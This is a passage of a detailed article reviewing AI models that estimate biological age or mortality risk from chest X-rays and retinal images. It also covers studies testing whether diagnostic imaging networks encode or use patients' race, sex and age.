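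The team then applied the network to 1,562 patients admitted to a Tokyo heart hospital with acute heart failure, and followed them for a median of 407 days. The hazard ratio for death or readmission with heart failure was 1.019 per additional year of age gap (95% confidence interval 1.005 to 1.032). The analysis adjusted for age, sex, body mass index, the heart's pumping strength and blood tests of heart strain, anaemia and kidney function. Among 3,586 heart patients in intensive care in Boston, the hazard ratio for death was 1.017 per year of gap, after adjusting for a similar but shorter list of factors.

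The gap added little to what doctors could already predict for the Tokyo patients. Patients who later died or returned to hospital had a higher average predicted risk than those who did not, and adding the gap widened this difference by only one percentage point. The paper also reports a much larger gain in model fit, a 402-point drop in AIC, where lower is better. A single extra variable with the statistical strength of this one should lower AIC by about 5, so the models with and without the gap probably included different numbers of patients, which would make the comparison invalid.

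A far larger study appeared in April 2026. *AI aging estimates based on chest x-rays linked to mortality*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes AgeNet, a network that Chang, Kim and colleagues trained on 111,266 X-rays from 64,254 Korean adults without symptoms. They applied it to 421,894 people who had come for routine check-ups, 6,506 of whom died over a median follow-up of 8.5 years. Among people whose estimated age was at least five years above their actual age, the adjusted hazard ratio for death was 1.26 for men and 1.52 for women.

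For the 179,667 people with three or more X-rays, the Korean team also measured how fast estimated age rose. They classed a rise of 0.5 to 1.5 years per calendar year as stable. Men whose estimates rose faster had 1.51 times the death rate of men in the stable group, and women whose estimates rose faster had 1.71 times the rate of women in the stable group. Women whose estimates rose more slowly had half the death rate of the stable group, but there was no significant difference among men.

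A speed calculated from a few images is a noisy measure. If posture and breathing made one person's estimate vary by 1.5 years from film to film, the slope through three yearly films would have a standard error of about 1.1 years per year, which is wider than the stable band. Longer intervals between films reduce this error. Random variation would weaken an association with death rather than create one, so the result is more impressive than the crude measure suggests.

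Mitsuyama, Matsumoto and colleagues (2023), in *Chest radiography as a biomarker of ageing*, defined normal ageing more carefully, building their model on X-rays of 36,051 people with no registered disease who attended check-ups at three Japanese institutions. The model's average error was 3.0 years at the institution they kept out of training. They then estimated the ages of 34,197 patients with known diseases at two other hospitals.

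They tested whether people with a larger gap were more likely to already have a disease, but did not follow anyone over time. They reported odds ratios, the factor by which each extra year of gap multiplies the odds of having the disease. After adjustment for age and other chronic diseases, the ratio was 1.08 for interstital lung disease (scarring or inflammation of the lung tissue), 1.05 for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, chronic kidney failure and liver cirrhosis, and 1.04 for high blood pressure and atrial fibrillation. It was 1.00 for heart failure, and most acute illnesses showed no association. The gap therefore seems to reflect damage that accumulates over years, as one would expect of ageing, but these results cannot show that it predicts later illness or death.

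### A model trained on deaths

The best-known chest X-ray model, CXR-Age, was trained on more than people's ages. Raghu, Weiss and colleagues (2021) developed it with X-rays from 116,035 people in *Deep Learning to Estimate Biological Age From Chest Radiographs*. According to Mass General's *Artificial Intelligence Estimates Biological Age, Predicts Mortality From a Chest X-ray*, the team first trained the network to estimate actual age. They then retrained it to estimate biological age, using a quarter of the X-ray arm of the PLCO trial, an American cancer screening study that recorded when participants died.

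According to Ieki and colleagues, the target in that second stage was a person's actual age plus the difference between their expected and actual age at death. A 60-year-old with an expected lifespan of 82 who died at 72 would have a target of 70.

CXR-Age is therefore a forecast of death expressed in years. The gap between it and a person's actual age should predict death, because the network was trained to find whatever in an X-ray is associated with dying early. Its success is evidence only that chest X-rays contain information about survival, whereas Ieki's and AgeNet's results support the more surprising claim that a network learns about health as a by-product of learning age.

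Raghu and colleagues tested the model on the remaining 40,967 people in that arm of PLCO, whom the trial followed for up to 23 years. The hazard ratio for death was 2.26 for five additional years of CXR-Age, compared with 1.77 for five additional years of actual age. For death from cardiovascular disease, it was 2.45 for CXR-Age and 1.82 for actual age. They found a similar pattern in 5,414 people from the NLST, a lung cancer screening trial, followed for up to 13 years.

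### Why estimates shrink toward the average

Comparing 2.26 with 1.77 is less informative than it looks, because the two kinds of year are not the same size. Age estimates usually cover a narrower range than actual ages. Training penalises large errors heavily, so when an image is ambiguous, the estimate that costs least lies somewhere between what the image suggests and the average age of the training group. For an ideally trained model, the slope of estimated against actual age equals the square of their correlation. With a slope of 0.8 and an average age of 60, the estimate is on average 60 + 0.8 × (actual age − 60):

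| Actual age | Average estimate | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 44 | +4 |
| 50 | 52 | +2 |
| 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 70 | 68 | −2 |
| 80 | 76 | −4 |

Everyone in this table is ageing normally, yet the 40-year-olds appear older than they are and the 80-year-olds younger. Because 80-year-olds die at a much higher rate, a researcher who compared raw gaps with deaths would wrongly conclude that looking young for one's age is dangerous.

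One remedy is to subtract the average gap for a person's age. An 80-year-old whose estimate is 78 has a raw gap of −2, but that estimate is two years above the average for 80-year-olds in the table. Researchers can also enter actual age into the survival model beside the gap. The two terms are then *a* × age + *b* × (estimate − age) = (*a* − *b*) × age + *b* × estimate, so *b* is the effect of the estimate among people of the same age. Ieki and colleagues included actual age, so shrinkage cannot explain their hazard ratio of 1.019 as long as the shrinkage follows a straight line with age.

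In Mitsuyama's study, the average error in estimated age at the outside institution was 3.1 years for people aged 61 to 80 but 7.9 years for those over 80. A correction fitted mainly to younger people may leave much of that error uncorrected in the group with the highest death rate. Comparing people only within narrow age bands would be safer.

Shrinkage is severe when a model meets patients unlike those it learned from. Stambollxhiu, Kumpf and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning-derived biological age from preoperative chest radiographs predicts mortality*, applied CXR-Age to 1,269 patients in Munich before procedures on the heart, most of them on a valve. Actual age had a standard deviation of 12.7 years, CXR-Age only 7.5, and the correlation between them was 0.77. The slope was therefore 0.77 × 7.5/12.7, or about 0.45. The team separated patients who received a new aortic valve through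 a catheter (TAVI) from all the others, most of whom had open surgery:

| | TAVI | Other procedures |
|---|---|---|
| Average actual age | 80.2 | 65.4 |
| Average CXR-Age | 74.2 | 67.6 |
| Average gap | −5.9 | +2.2 |
| CXR-Age expected from shrinkage alone | 74.3 | 67.5 |

The paper describes the TAVI patients as looking biologically younger than their age, although they scored higher on both standard surgical risk scales. The last row comes from a straight line with a slope of 0.45 through the whole cohort's averages, and it reproduces both groups almost exactly. The published spreads also imply slopes of 0.4 to 0.5 within each group, so the difference between the groups did not create the pattern.

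The same problem affects the study's finding on complications. Major complications occurred in 17.3% of patients with a gap of more than ten years and 9.2% of those with a gap within five years of zero. With so much shrinkage, most people with a large positive gap will be relatively young, and the younger patients mostly had open surgery. Major complications occurred in about 12% of patients who had other procedures and 4% of TAVI patients, so the type of procedure could explain part of the difference.

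Compression also inflates hazard ratios. Suppose CXR-Age were only actual age compressed with a slope of 0.7. Five years on its scale would then equal about seven real years, and its hazard ratio would be 1.77^(1/0.7), or 2.26, which is the figure that Raghu and colleagues published. But CXR-Age must contain information beyond actual age, because it also improved a model that already included actual age, and a rescaled copy of age would have added nothing. That improvement is better evidence than the higher hazard ratio.

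AUC avoids the problem because it depends only on how a measure ranks people. In Munich, CXR-Age predicted death within 30 days with an AUC of 0.952 in the TAVI group, compared with 0.880 for actual age. In the other group, the AUCs were 0.874 and 0.786. Neither difference was statistically significant, with 7 deaths in one group and 12 in the other.

### Why a perfect age estimate would be useless

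The gap between a person's estimated and actual age is informative only if some of the model's errors reflect health. If a model estimated everyone's age exactly, every gap would be zero and could predict nothing. Random guesses would be equally useless.

Making a model better at estimating age can therefore make it a worse marker of ageing. The cartilage of the first rib and the wall of the aorta, the main artery leaving the heart, both harden with age. If smoking and blood pressure affect the aorta much more than the rib, the rib will be a better guide to a person's age in years, but the aorta will be a better guide to their health. A model trained only to estimate age accurately will then put more weight on the rib.

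Researchers often judge an ageing marker by how closely it estimates actual age. For example, *Deep neural network-estimated age using optical coherence tomography predicts mortality* compares its age error of 3.27 years with those of other markers and counts its smaller error as an advantage. A more relevant criterion, from the American Federation for Aging Research and cited in *Genomic determinants of biological age estimated by deep learning*, is that a biomarker of ageing should predict longevity better than actual age does.

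Errors unrelated to health also dilute the hazard ratio. Suppose real differences in ageing make up a quarter of the gap's variance, and poor positioning, faint images and the model's limits make up the rest. If a year of real additional ageing raised the death rate by 9%, as an ordinary year of life does, the hazard ratio per year of measured gap would be about 1.09^0.25, or 1.02. Most published figures for age-only models are close to this. They are equally compatible with a gap that contains little noise and has a weak effect on survival, and a survival analysis of single images cannot distinguish the two explanations. Taking two X-rays of each person on the same day would help by showing how much the gap varies when the person has not changed.

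### Whether the models detect anything new

Researchers have had more success finding what age models respond to than what race models respond to. In Ieki's maps, the network responded mainly to the top of the mediastinum (the space between the lungs, which contains the arch of the aorta), the breastbone, the collarbones and the shoulders. In maps that Mitsuyama and colleagues averaged by age group, the top of the mediastinum raised the age estimates, more strongly in older people, and the lower lungs lowered them in young people. *Using Deep Neural Networks for Predicting Age and Sex*, a study of 47,060 healthy adults whose model had an average error of 2.1 years, lists the spine, first ribs, aortic arch, heart, rib cage and soft tissue as features the model responded to.

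Radiologists already associate most of these regions with age. The aorta lengthens, bends and collects calcium, the vertebrae change shape, and the lungs develop signs of emphysema. Mitsuyama and colleagues cite a 1983 study that followed such changes by hand in healthy men. The networks estimate age more precisely than the radiologists and physicians in Ieki's test, who could see the same bones and vessels but were still off by ten years.

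The features that reveal age may not be the ones that predict death. AuntMinnie's *CXR-Age algorithm validated in large cohort of Asian individuals* shows one case from a Korean test of the model. CXR-Age estimated a 56-year-old man's age at 68, and its map highlighted the aortic arch and the upper spine. He died of lung cancer seven years later. The arch may have reflected the effects of smoking, which also causes lung cancer, or his death may have been unrelated to the estimate.

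Several teams tested whether their models add information beyond what a radiologist would report. Raghu and colleagues added CXR-Age to a model that already included risk factors and the findings on the X-ray. Lu and colleagues trained an earlier network, CXR-risk, directly on deaths over 12 years. The review *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Cardiovascular Diseases from Chest Radiography* reports a hazard ratio of 18.3 between the network's highest and lowest risk groups in PLCO, and an association that remained after adjustment for radiologists' findings, age, sex and diabetes. Ieki and colleagues used a separate network to score how abnormal each X-ray looked, and the age gap improved their predictions even after they included that score.

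These adjustments show that the networks extract more than people wrote down, but not that they detect something unknown. For example, a radiologist searching for cancer may not mention a slightly calcified aorta in a 65-year-old. A network that measured the calcium precisely would predict death better than the report, but it would be using a sign that radiologists have known for decades.

Researchers could settle this by measuring the familiar signs equally precisely. *Explainable Biological Age from Automated Chest Radiography–based Organ Quantifications* describes qCXR-bioage, a tool that calculates biological age from clinical data and five automated measurements (lung area, probability of emphysema, diameter of the aorta, area of the heart and bone density). If the gap from a network like AgeNet stopped predicting death once the survival model included these five measurements, the network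 would have found nothing new. If the gap still predicted death, researchers could cover the aorta, spine and ribs in turn to find where the remaining information lies.

Some of that information may be about body size. Among the heart failure patients in Ieki's study, taller and heavier people had lower estimated ages. Heavier patients also had better outcomes. The team adjusted for body mass index but not for height. Height depends partly on birth year and childhood nutrition, so a network could use it to estimate when a person was born without detecting any ageing.

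### A comparison with DNA clocks

Many researchers measure biological age with epigenetic clocks, which use methylation, chemical tags on DNA whose pattern changes over a lifetime. Chandra, Short and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning chest X-ray age, epigenetic aging clocks*, compared CXR-Age with two of these clocks in the Project Baseline Health Study. The clocks differ in the same way as AgeNet and CXR-Age. The older one, Horvath Age, estimates actual age, and the newer one, DNAm PhenoAge, estimates a score derived from blood tests that predict death.

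Stambollxhiu and colleagues cite this comparison as evidence that CXR-Age correlates with calcium in the heart's arteries, risk factors for heart disease and frailty. These outcomes favour an X-ray because it shows the heart and aorta directly, whereas a DNA clock based on blood cells can reflect heart disease only indirectly. CXR-Age also had an advantage over Horvath Age because it was retrained on deaths. A comparison on deaths from causes outside the chest would be fairer to the DNA clocks. Chandra and colleagues studied early signs of disease in living people, so the comparison does not show which measure better predicts survival.

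### Portable machines, hospitals and volunteers

The way staff take an X-ray could link the age gap to death even if patients did not differ in ageing. If a network estimates higher ages from bedside, front-to-back images, perhaps because the heart appears larger in them, the sickest patients will tend to have the largest gaps, because they are more often X-rayed in bed. This could explain Ieki's results, which came from one group of patients with acute heart failure and one in intensive care and were not adjusted for the direction of the beam.

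The patient's position during imaging cannot explain the results from screening, because people who attend a check-up or join a screening trial are well enough to stand in front of a detector. Mitsuyama and colleagues used only standing, back-to-front images, as did the Munich team.

Differences between hospitals are a more likely problem for the screening studies. As with race, pooling hospitals can create a signal that exists in none of them, for example if the hospital whose machine makes patients look older also serves a poorer town with a higher death rate. This can't have happened in Ieki's groups, because each came from a single hospital. The Munich study is the only one of these to avoid both problems, because it used one hospital and one view, but it had too few deaths to establish that CXR-Age predicted death better than actual age.

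Who gets an X-ray also affects what a network learns as normal. Ieki and colleagues acknowledge that everyone in their training data had some medical reason for the image. A typical 70-year-old in such a collection is less healthy than a typical 70-year-old in the general population, so the network treats some illness as ordinary ageing. RSNA's *Predicting Respiratory Disease Mortality with Chest X-Ray* notes that people in East Asia often pay for their own check-ups. Those who can pay tend to be healthier, so images from check-ups have the opposite bias.

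An X-ray may also show early signs of an undiagnosed illness. If a hidden tumour raises the estimated age, the gap between estimated and actual age would correctly predict death and could be useful, but it would reflect disease, not the pace of ageing. Researchers can use a simple test of how much this contributes, which is to leave out deaths in the first few years of follow-up.

### Retinal age

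Studies of retinal photographs have produced hazard ratios of similar size. In a study of UK Biobank volunteers by Zhu and colleagues (2022), the multivariable-adjusted hazard ratio for death was 1.02 for each additional year of retinal age gap (confidence interval 1.00 to 1.03), according to the review *Functional, molecular, and digital measurements of biological age*. The lower limit of that interval is at or near no effect. *Central retinal volume derived from optical coherence tomography* adds that the gap predicted death from other causes but not from cardiovascular disease. That is odd, because blood vessels contribute most to the age estimates in related work by the group that wrote *Accelerated retinal ageing and multimorbidity in middle-aged and older adults*.

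Ahadi and colleagues (2023) describe a model called eyeAge in *Longitudinal fundus imaging and its genome-wide association analysis*. They trained it only to predict age, using photographs from EyePACS, the American diabetic screening service. The model's average error was 2.86 years on EyePACS and 3.30 years on UK Biobank. After adjustment for phenotypic age, a measure of biological age from blood tests, eyeAge's hazard ratio for death was 1.026, so the two measures do not fully overlap.

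They also searched UK Biobank participants' DNA for variants associated with a larger gap, and found several. Reducing the activity of the fruit fly's version of the gene with the strongest association slowed vision loss in ageing flies. The genetic associations are good evidence that the gap is more than random error, but weaker evidence that it measures ageing throughout the body, since a gene could affect the gap by changing only the eye.

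RetiAGE, a marker that Nusinovici and colleagues presented in 2022, estimates the probability that a person is 65 or older rather than an age gap. According to *Retinal biological age correlates with bone mineral density and fracture risk score*, RetiAGE's developers trained a network to estimate this probability using 129,236 photographs of 40,480 Koreans. The score should differ most between people near 65, because it is usually obvious which side of 65 someone of 45 or 85 is on. Hazard ratios for RetiAGE are therefore not comparable with hazard ratios per year of age gap.

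*Deep learning aging marker from retinal images*, the study that adapted the RETFound model, reports hazard ratios of 1.03 to 1.20 per standard deviation of the gap for death and several diseases, including stroke, dementia and heart disease. These ratios are adjusted for social background and common cardiovascular risk factors. A hazard ratio of 1.02 per year corresponds to about 1.08 for a standard deviation of four years, so the results are broadly consistent with the earlier ones. Adding the gap significantly improved the model's ranking of people by risk of death, but for most of the diseases the improvement was modest and not significant.

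Changes within a person over time are harder to attribute to camera or background. *Association between the retinal age gap and systemic diseases* reports that, in the Nagahama study in Japan, the gap was larger in people with diabetes and grew after people developed high blood pressure or high cholesterol. Both conditions can alter retinal vessels, so changes in the vessels are a plausible cause of the growth.

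Retinal photographs have a selection problem that X-rays mostly do not. Software discards poor-quality images before estimating age, and the people it excludes more often have small pupils or cataracts. They are likely to be older and sicker than the rest, so the studies may miss the most informative people. Diabetes and smoking also cloud the lens, so a network that responds to haze in the picture could predict earlier death without using the retina.

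### CXR-Lung-Risk and the evidence of benefit

CXR-Lung-Risk uses a chest X-ray to estimate a person's risk of dying from lung disease. Researchers trained it directly on deaths from lung disease, and the score is expressed in years only as a convenient scale. In *Deep learning to estimate lung disease mortality from chest radiographs*, the average score was 63.0 among people screened in PLCO, 66.1 among the heavy smokers in the NLST and 70.5 among patients with lung cancer. The score predicted death from lung disease independently of age, smoking and the findings in the radiologist's report.

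The score was trained on images from an American trial in which most participants were White. But RSNA, the radiologists' society, reports that it also identified people at high risk among 36,924 Koreans who attended health check-ups. Over a median of 11 years, 264 of them died of respiratory disease. People whose scores rose over three years had worse outcomes. Predictions of mortality seem to transfer between countries better than predictions of race, perhaps because emphysema looks much the same everywhere while racial categories differ.

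A score trained to predict death is easier to interpret than an age gap, because there is no need to establish whether errors in estimating age carry information about the risk of death. The score still reflects a statistical association, and does not explain why a patient is at risk or which treatment would help.

None of these studies tested whether giving an estimated age or risk score to doctors or patients improves anyone's health. Stambollxhiu and colleagues suggest exercise and other preparation before surgery for patients who look old for their age, but did not test this. In RSNA's report on CXR-Lung-Risk, the radiologist Eduardo Farina argues that "we need randomized controlled trials where care decisions are based on AI predictions". Hyungjin Kim, the senior author of the Korean test, says that death is a rather abstract outcome for a clinic, and that researchers should link the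 score to particular lung diseases or to the effect of treatment.

A trial could fail even if the associations are real, because the effects are small. About 15 of every 1,000 people in the AgeNet study died over 8.5 years. A hazard ratio of 1.26 would raise a man's risk from that average to about 19 in 1,000, so more than 98% of such men would still be alive. Doctors would probably advise them, as they would anyone, to stop smoking, exercise and control their blood pressure. A trial would have to show that knowing the estimated age makes patients more likely to follow this advice, or helps doctors find a treatable disease they would otherwise miss.

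## Tests of whether diagnostic models use race, sex and age

Most of the networks described so far were trained only to predict race, sex, age or the risk of death. Hospitals are more likely to install a network that looks for disease, and its diagnoses could be influenced by a patient's race, sex or age even though no one trained it to use them. Researchers have to distinguish whether a model can predict these attributes from an image, whether a network trained to find disease encodes them, and whether they change its diagnosis.

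Models can predict race, sex and age from chest X-rays, but this doesn't show whether a diagnostic model encodes these attributes or uses them in its diagnosis. A network can encode an attribute that its final layer ignores, as Glocker and colleagues illustrated with colours and shapes. Sex, for example, changes the diagnosis only if a man and a woman with the same signs of disease get different scores.

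The cleanest test would change only a patient's race and check whether the diagnosis changes, which is easy when race is stated in text. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* describes an experiment in which three models from 2025 (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) diagnosed 286 cases, each presented with eight combinations of race and sex. With basic instructions, ten comparisons between groups showed a significant difference in accuracy, and Black patients had the lower accuracy in four of them. Because the case stayed the same, any real difference must come from the stated race or sex, although chance may explain some of the ten. When the models had to reason step by step, no difference was significant.

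No one knows which parts of an X-ray contain the information about race, so no one can edit the image to change only that information. Researchers therefore have to test indirectly whether a model uses it.

### Missed disease in some groups

Much of the concern comes from Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*. They trained a standard network on each of three public collections (MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and ChestX-ray14) and on all three combined, 707,626 images in total. They then measured how often a network gave the output "no finding" to patients whose records listed a disease, which they call the underdiagnosis rate. These errors matter most in triage, where software that labels an ill person healthy sends that person to the back of the queue.

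Of the datasets in their study, only MIMIC-CXR included race and insurance records. In that dataset, the underdiagnosis rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black patients, Hispanic patients and people on Medicaid than for other groups. The rate was often higher still for people in two of these groups. For example, it was higher for Hispanic women than for White women. In ChestX-ray14, the rate was highest for men and for patients over 80, but the test set included only 37 images labelled "no finding" from people over 80.

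Groups with more missed disease also had fewer false alarms. Random errors would raise both rates, so the team concluded that the networks selectively label these groups as healthy. The conclusion is fair, but it does not explain why the networks do this. A network that gives younger people higher "no finding" scores because they are healthier would produce the same pattern at a single threshold.

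Which group seems worse off also depends on the measure chosen. Suppose 1,000 young patients include 100 who are ill, and 1,000 old patients include 600. A model misses 30% of the ill young patients and 15% of the ill old ones, and it correctly clears 90% of the healthy people in both groups. Ill young patients are twice as likely to be missed as ill old ones. But among the people the model clears, 30 of 840 young patients (4%) and 90 of 450 old ones (20%) are actually ill, so its all-clear is much more reliable for the young. Seyyed-Kalantari's team found this reversal in their data, where a "no finding" result was more reliable for women and younger people.

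The result for race is limited because MIMIC-CXR lacks race and insurance data for about 100,000 X-rays, which come from patients seen only in the emergency department. The study therefore could not compare racial groups among these patients, and automated triage would probably be used most on patients like these.

### How much of the gap comes from the mix of patients

A model can miss disease more often in one group without using group membership if that group more often has diseases that are hard to see. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that the patients their networks missed were more likely than other ill patients to have a lung lesion and less likely to have a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung).

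In MIMIC-CXR, about 26% of Black patients' X-rays with any finding show an effusion, compared with 38% of White patients', based on counts from Glocker and colleagues. Suppose a model misses 10% of ill patients who have an effusion and 30% of those who do not, whatever their race. It would miss 24.8% of ill Black patients and 22.4% of ill White patients. The difference in effusion rates would produce this gap of 2.4 percentage points even though the model treats both groups alike.

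Glocker's team measured how much of the real gap arises in this way. They trained networks on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR and set each threshold so that the network wrongly cleared 20% of ill patients overall. For effusion, they set it so that 20% of patients without one got a false alarm. They then resampled the test sets, using some images several times and others not at all, until the racial groups had equal numbers, similar ages and the same rates of disease.

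| | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ill patients wrongly given "no finding"** | | | |
| MIMIC-CXR, original test set | 19% | 17% | 25% |
| MIMIC-CXR, resampled | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| CheXpert, original test set | 20% | 20% | 23% |
| CheXpert, resampled | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| **Effusions detected** | | | |
| MIMIC-CXR, original test set | 84% | 84% | 79% |
| MIMIC-CXR, resampled | 85% | 82% | 80% |
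| CheXpert, original test set | 77% | 78% | 71% |
| CheXpert, resampled | 78% | 80% | 72% |

For "no finding", the gap between Black and White patients disappeared in CheXpert and shrank from six points to one in MIMIC-CXR, but for effusion it did not shrink. Sutariya and Petersen summarise the study as showing that such disparities tend to disappear after researchers control for age, sex and disease, which is true of "no finding" but not of effusion.

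The effusion gap differs between the two hospitals. In MIMIC-CXR the network distinguished patients with effusion from those without about as well among Black patients as among White patients (AUC 0.90 and 0.89), but it gave Black patients fewer false alarms, so the shared threshold was too high for them. In CheXpert the AUC was slightly lower for Black patients (0.85 compared with 0.87), and moving the threshold would not fully close the gap.

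Glocker and colleagues also tested each network on the other hospital's patients. The gaps barely changed, even though the two training sets differ in their patients and rates of disease. The researchers suggest that the gaps may come from the make-up of the test sets, not from bias the networks learned. That explanation is plausible for "no finding", but the experiment cannot detect a bias that both training sets share, and effusions are less common among Black patients in both.

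Resampling also cannot repair wrong labels. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues note that no one had checked whether the software that extracts labels from radiologists' reports works equally well for every group. The radiologists may also have missed more disease in some groups. If a network detects an effusion that the radiologist overlooked, the evaluation counts it as a false positive. Correcting this would take new labels, ideally from several radiologists or from a more accurate test such as CT.

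### Race in the features of disease networks

The preprint by Banerjee and colleagues describes the probe that started the discussion of encoding. The probe predicted race from a network trained to detect disease in MIMIC-CXR, with an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients, 0.84 for White patients and 0.80 for Asian patients. A network trained to recognise the same patient in different X-rays gave similar AUCs, between 0.83 and 0.90. The tables in the journal version omit these figures.

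The preprint concludes that disease networks are likely to learn cues related to race and use them in their decisions. The probe supports at most the claim that the networks learn these cues. Glocker and colleagues compare a probe to a diagnostic test that never misses a case but raises an unknown number of false alarms. If a probe failed completely, that would be evidence that the network does not use race, but a successful probe proves little.

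They demonstrated this by probing four networks on CheXpert:

| Network whose features the probe used | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to detect disease in all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Trained to detect disease in White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Trained on everyday photographs (ImageNet) | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights, no training | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

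A probe predicted race as well from the ImageNet network's features as from the disease network's, although the ImageNet network had learned to recognise things like dogs and cars and had never processed an X-ray. Even a network with random weights preserved some of the information. A probe AUC of 0.78 therefore mostly reflects how much information about race remains after almost any network processes an X-ray, and is weak evidence of what a network learned from training on disease.

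The result was the same for sex, with AUCs above 0.90 for both the ImageNet network and the disease networks. When the team trained a network to predict disease, race and sex together, its AUC for race averaged about 0.17 higher than that of the probe on the disease network. Training on disease alone evidently leaves much of the racial information in the images unextracted.

### Why the probe results range from 0.64 to 0.86

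On MIMIC-CXR, Sutariya and Petersen's probe, described earlier, reached only 0.64, compared with 0.80 to 0.86 in the preprint. Several differences in design could explain the gap.

The test set has 35 positive examples of each of 11 disease labels for each racial group, so the probe could gain very little from differences in illness between the groups. In ordinary MIMIC-CXR data, disease labels alone predict race with an AUC of up to 0.61, so a probe's score on an unbalanced test set partly reflects differences in illness.

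They also included Hispanic patients, whom Gichoya's team left out. Hispanic patients can be of any race, which probably makes them harder to separate from the other groups and lowers the average. For each patient, they kept only the image with the most disease labels. This selects images of patients at their sickest, and heavy disease may hide other features. It left 34,400 training images, compared with 110,280 in Glocker's MIMIC-CXR work.

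The training method may also have reduced how much demographic information the network encoded. Training used only frontal views, randomly rotated and flipped, and earlier research had linked these choices to less bias. If the training method explains the low figure, similar methods could help build networks that encode less of this information, but if the test set explains it, the figure reflects a stricter measurement of about the same amount of encoding.

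Sutariya and Petersen did not probe an ImageNet network or an untrained one, so their score of 0.64 has no baseline. Running Glocker's four networks on Sutariya and Petersen's test set would provide one. If the ImageNet network also scored 0.64, disease training would have added no racial information in either study, and the two studies would agree despite their different numbers.

### Whether the information reaches the diagnosis

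A network trained to minimise errors uses race only to the extent that race helps it predict the disease labels, and in these datasets race helps little. Black patients account for 12% of the MIMIC-CXR images with an effusion and 21% of those without, so a model given only whether a patient was Black would predict effusion with an AUC of 0.54, compared with 0.90 for the network trained on the images. In CheXpert, the corresponding AUCs are 0.51 and 0.87.

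Using race could change the results for borderline patients even if it raises AUC only slightly. In MIMIC-CXR, effusion appears in 16% of Black patients' images and 27% of White patients', so the odds are about half as high for Black patients. If an ambiguous shadow means a 40% chance of effusion in a White patient, a network that combined the same shadow with race would estimate about 26% for a Black patient. With a threshold of 30%, it would flag the White patient but not the Black patient.

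Resampling the test set would not remove this kind of shortcut, because the network learned the difference in training. The gap for "no finding" mostly vanished after resampling, which is evidence against a large racial shortcut there. The gap for effusion remained, in the direction a shortcut would produce. But milder effusions or less accurate labels in Black patients would leave the same gap, so the result does not identify the cause.

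Glocker and colleagues also examined the network's features, a list of 1,024 numbers for each image. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which these numbers vary most, and plotted the patients along the first four. In the disease network, the main direction separated ill from healthy patients, and the plots showed no obvious pattern by race or sex. Younger patients clustered towards "no finding", as expected given their better health.

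In the network trained to predict disease, sex and race together, the first direction mainly reflected sex, the second disease, and the third and fourth race. These directions are at right angles, so moving along either race direction does not change a patient's position on the disease direction. This network detected disease about as well as the ordinary one. If race and sex were useful for diagnosis, one might expect labels for them to improve detection, but an ordinary network that had already inferred them would gain nothing from the labels.

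The team reports no strong evidence that the networks use race, but says its plots could miss weak links. One result does suggest that they use race. Even in the resampled data, Black and White patients had significantly different distributions of effusion scores. This result deserves more weight than the plots because the scores are closer to the diagnosis than any direction in the features is.

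*Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2022) applied the same approach to a proprietary foundation model, with a more worrying result. The model was trained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays from India and the United States. Outside users can send it images and get back features, but they cannot adjust its weights. Along the first three directions, 10 of 12 comparisons between the sexes or racial groups differed significantly, compared with 4 of 12 for the ordinary CheXpert network.

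They then trained three classifiers on the foundation model's features and scored each by its sensitivity minus its false positive rate. The score for effusion in Black patients was 10.7% to 11.6% below the classifier's average over all groups, and the score for "no finding" in women was 6.8% to 7.8% below. Here stronger encoding accompanied larger gaps in diagnosis. But all of the CheXpert network's weights were adjusted to the hospital's images, while the foundation model's stayed fixed, and the classifiers built on the foundation model were less accurate overall. The larger gaps could therefore come from the stronger encoding, from features that suit the data less well, or both.

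### Changing how strongly a network encodes an attribute

Researchers can test whether a model's encoding of an attribute affects its diagnoses by changing how strongly the model encodes it and measuring the effect. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) describes such a test and applies it to radiology and dermatology. The test gives a disease network a second output that predicts an attribute such as age. Both outputs share the earlier layers, so the training signal from the age output can make those layers encode age more strongly or, with its sign reversed, less strongly.

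In one test, researchers train a series of diagnostic networks that encode age with increasing strength and measure how unequally each one performs across ages. If performance becomes more unequal as the encoding gets stronger, the networks are probably using age as a shortcut. If the inequality stays the same, it must have another cause.

Age is a difficult case for these tests because it raises the risk of many diseases. A network may use age as a doctor would, and its performance may differ across ages because older lungs are harder to interpret. Brown and colleagues found that shortcuts explained the unfairness in some cases but not in others. Reducing the age information in a model's features may also remove signs of disease that resemble ageing, so researchers need to check that overall accuracy holds up as they do this.

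In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested many networks to see whether those that encode more about race, sex and age also treat groups less equally. They used images from radiology, dermatology and ophthalmology, including six chest X-ray collections from around the world. In the main experiment, according to Trafton's MIT News article *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, the team trained networks on the Boston collection to detect fluid, a collapsed lung or an enlarged heart. Most of the networks were less accurate for some groups than others, and those that predicted race, sex and age best had the largest gaps.

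Demographic shortcuts could explain this correlation, but so could other factors. A network that trains for longer may encode more information of every kind and also reproduce label errors more closely, including errors concentrated in one group. Its gaps between groups would then grow along with its encoding of race, even if its final layer ignored race. Brown's approach gives better evidence of whether networks use shortcuts because it deliberately changes the encoding of one attribute.

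Vision-language models raise the same concern. They learn from X-rays paired with radiologists' reports, not from a list of diseases to predict, and diagnose by checking whether an image matches a phrase such as "pleural effusion" better than its opposite. The 2025 study by Yang and colleagues that tested radiologists on race, sex and age also found that these models encode demographic information and underdiagnose marginalised groups more than radiologists do, with the highest underdiagnosis rates in combined groups such as Black women. The comparison with radiologists shows that the gaps do not arise only because some patients are harder to diagnose. Like the earlier correlation, however, it does not prove that the encoded information causes the gaps.

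### Training on deliberately skewed data

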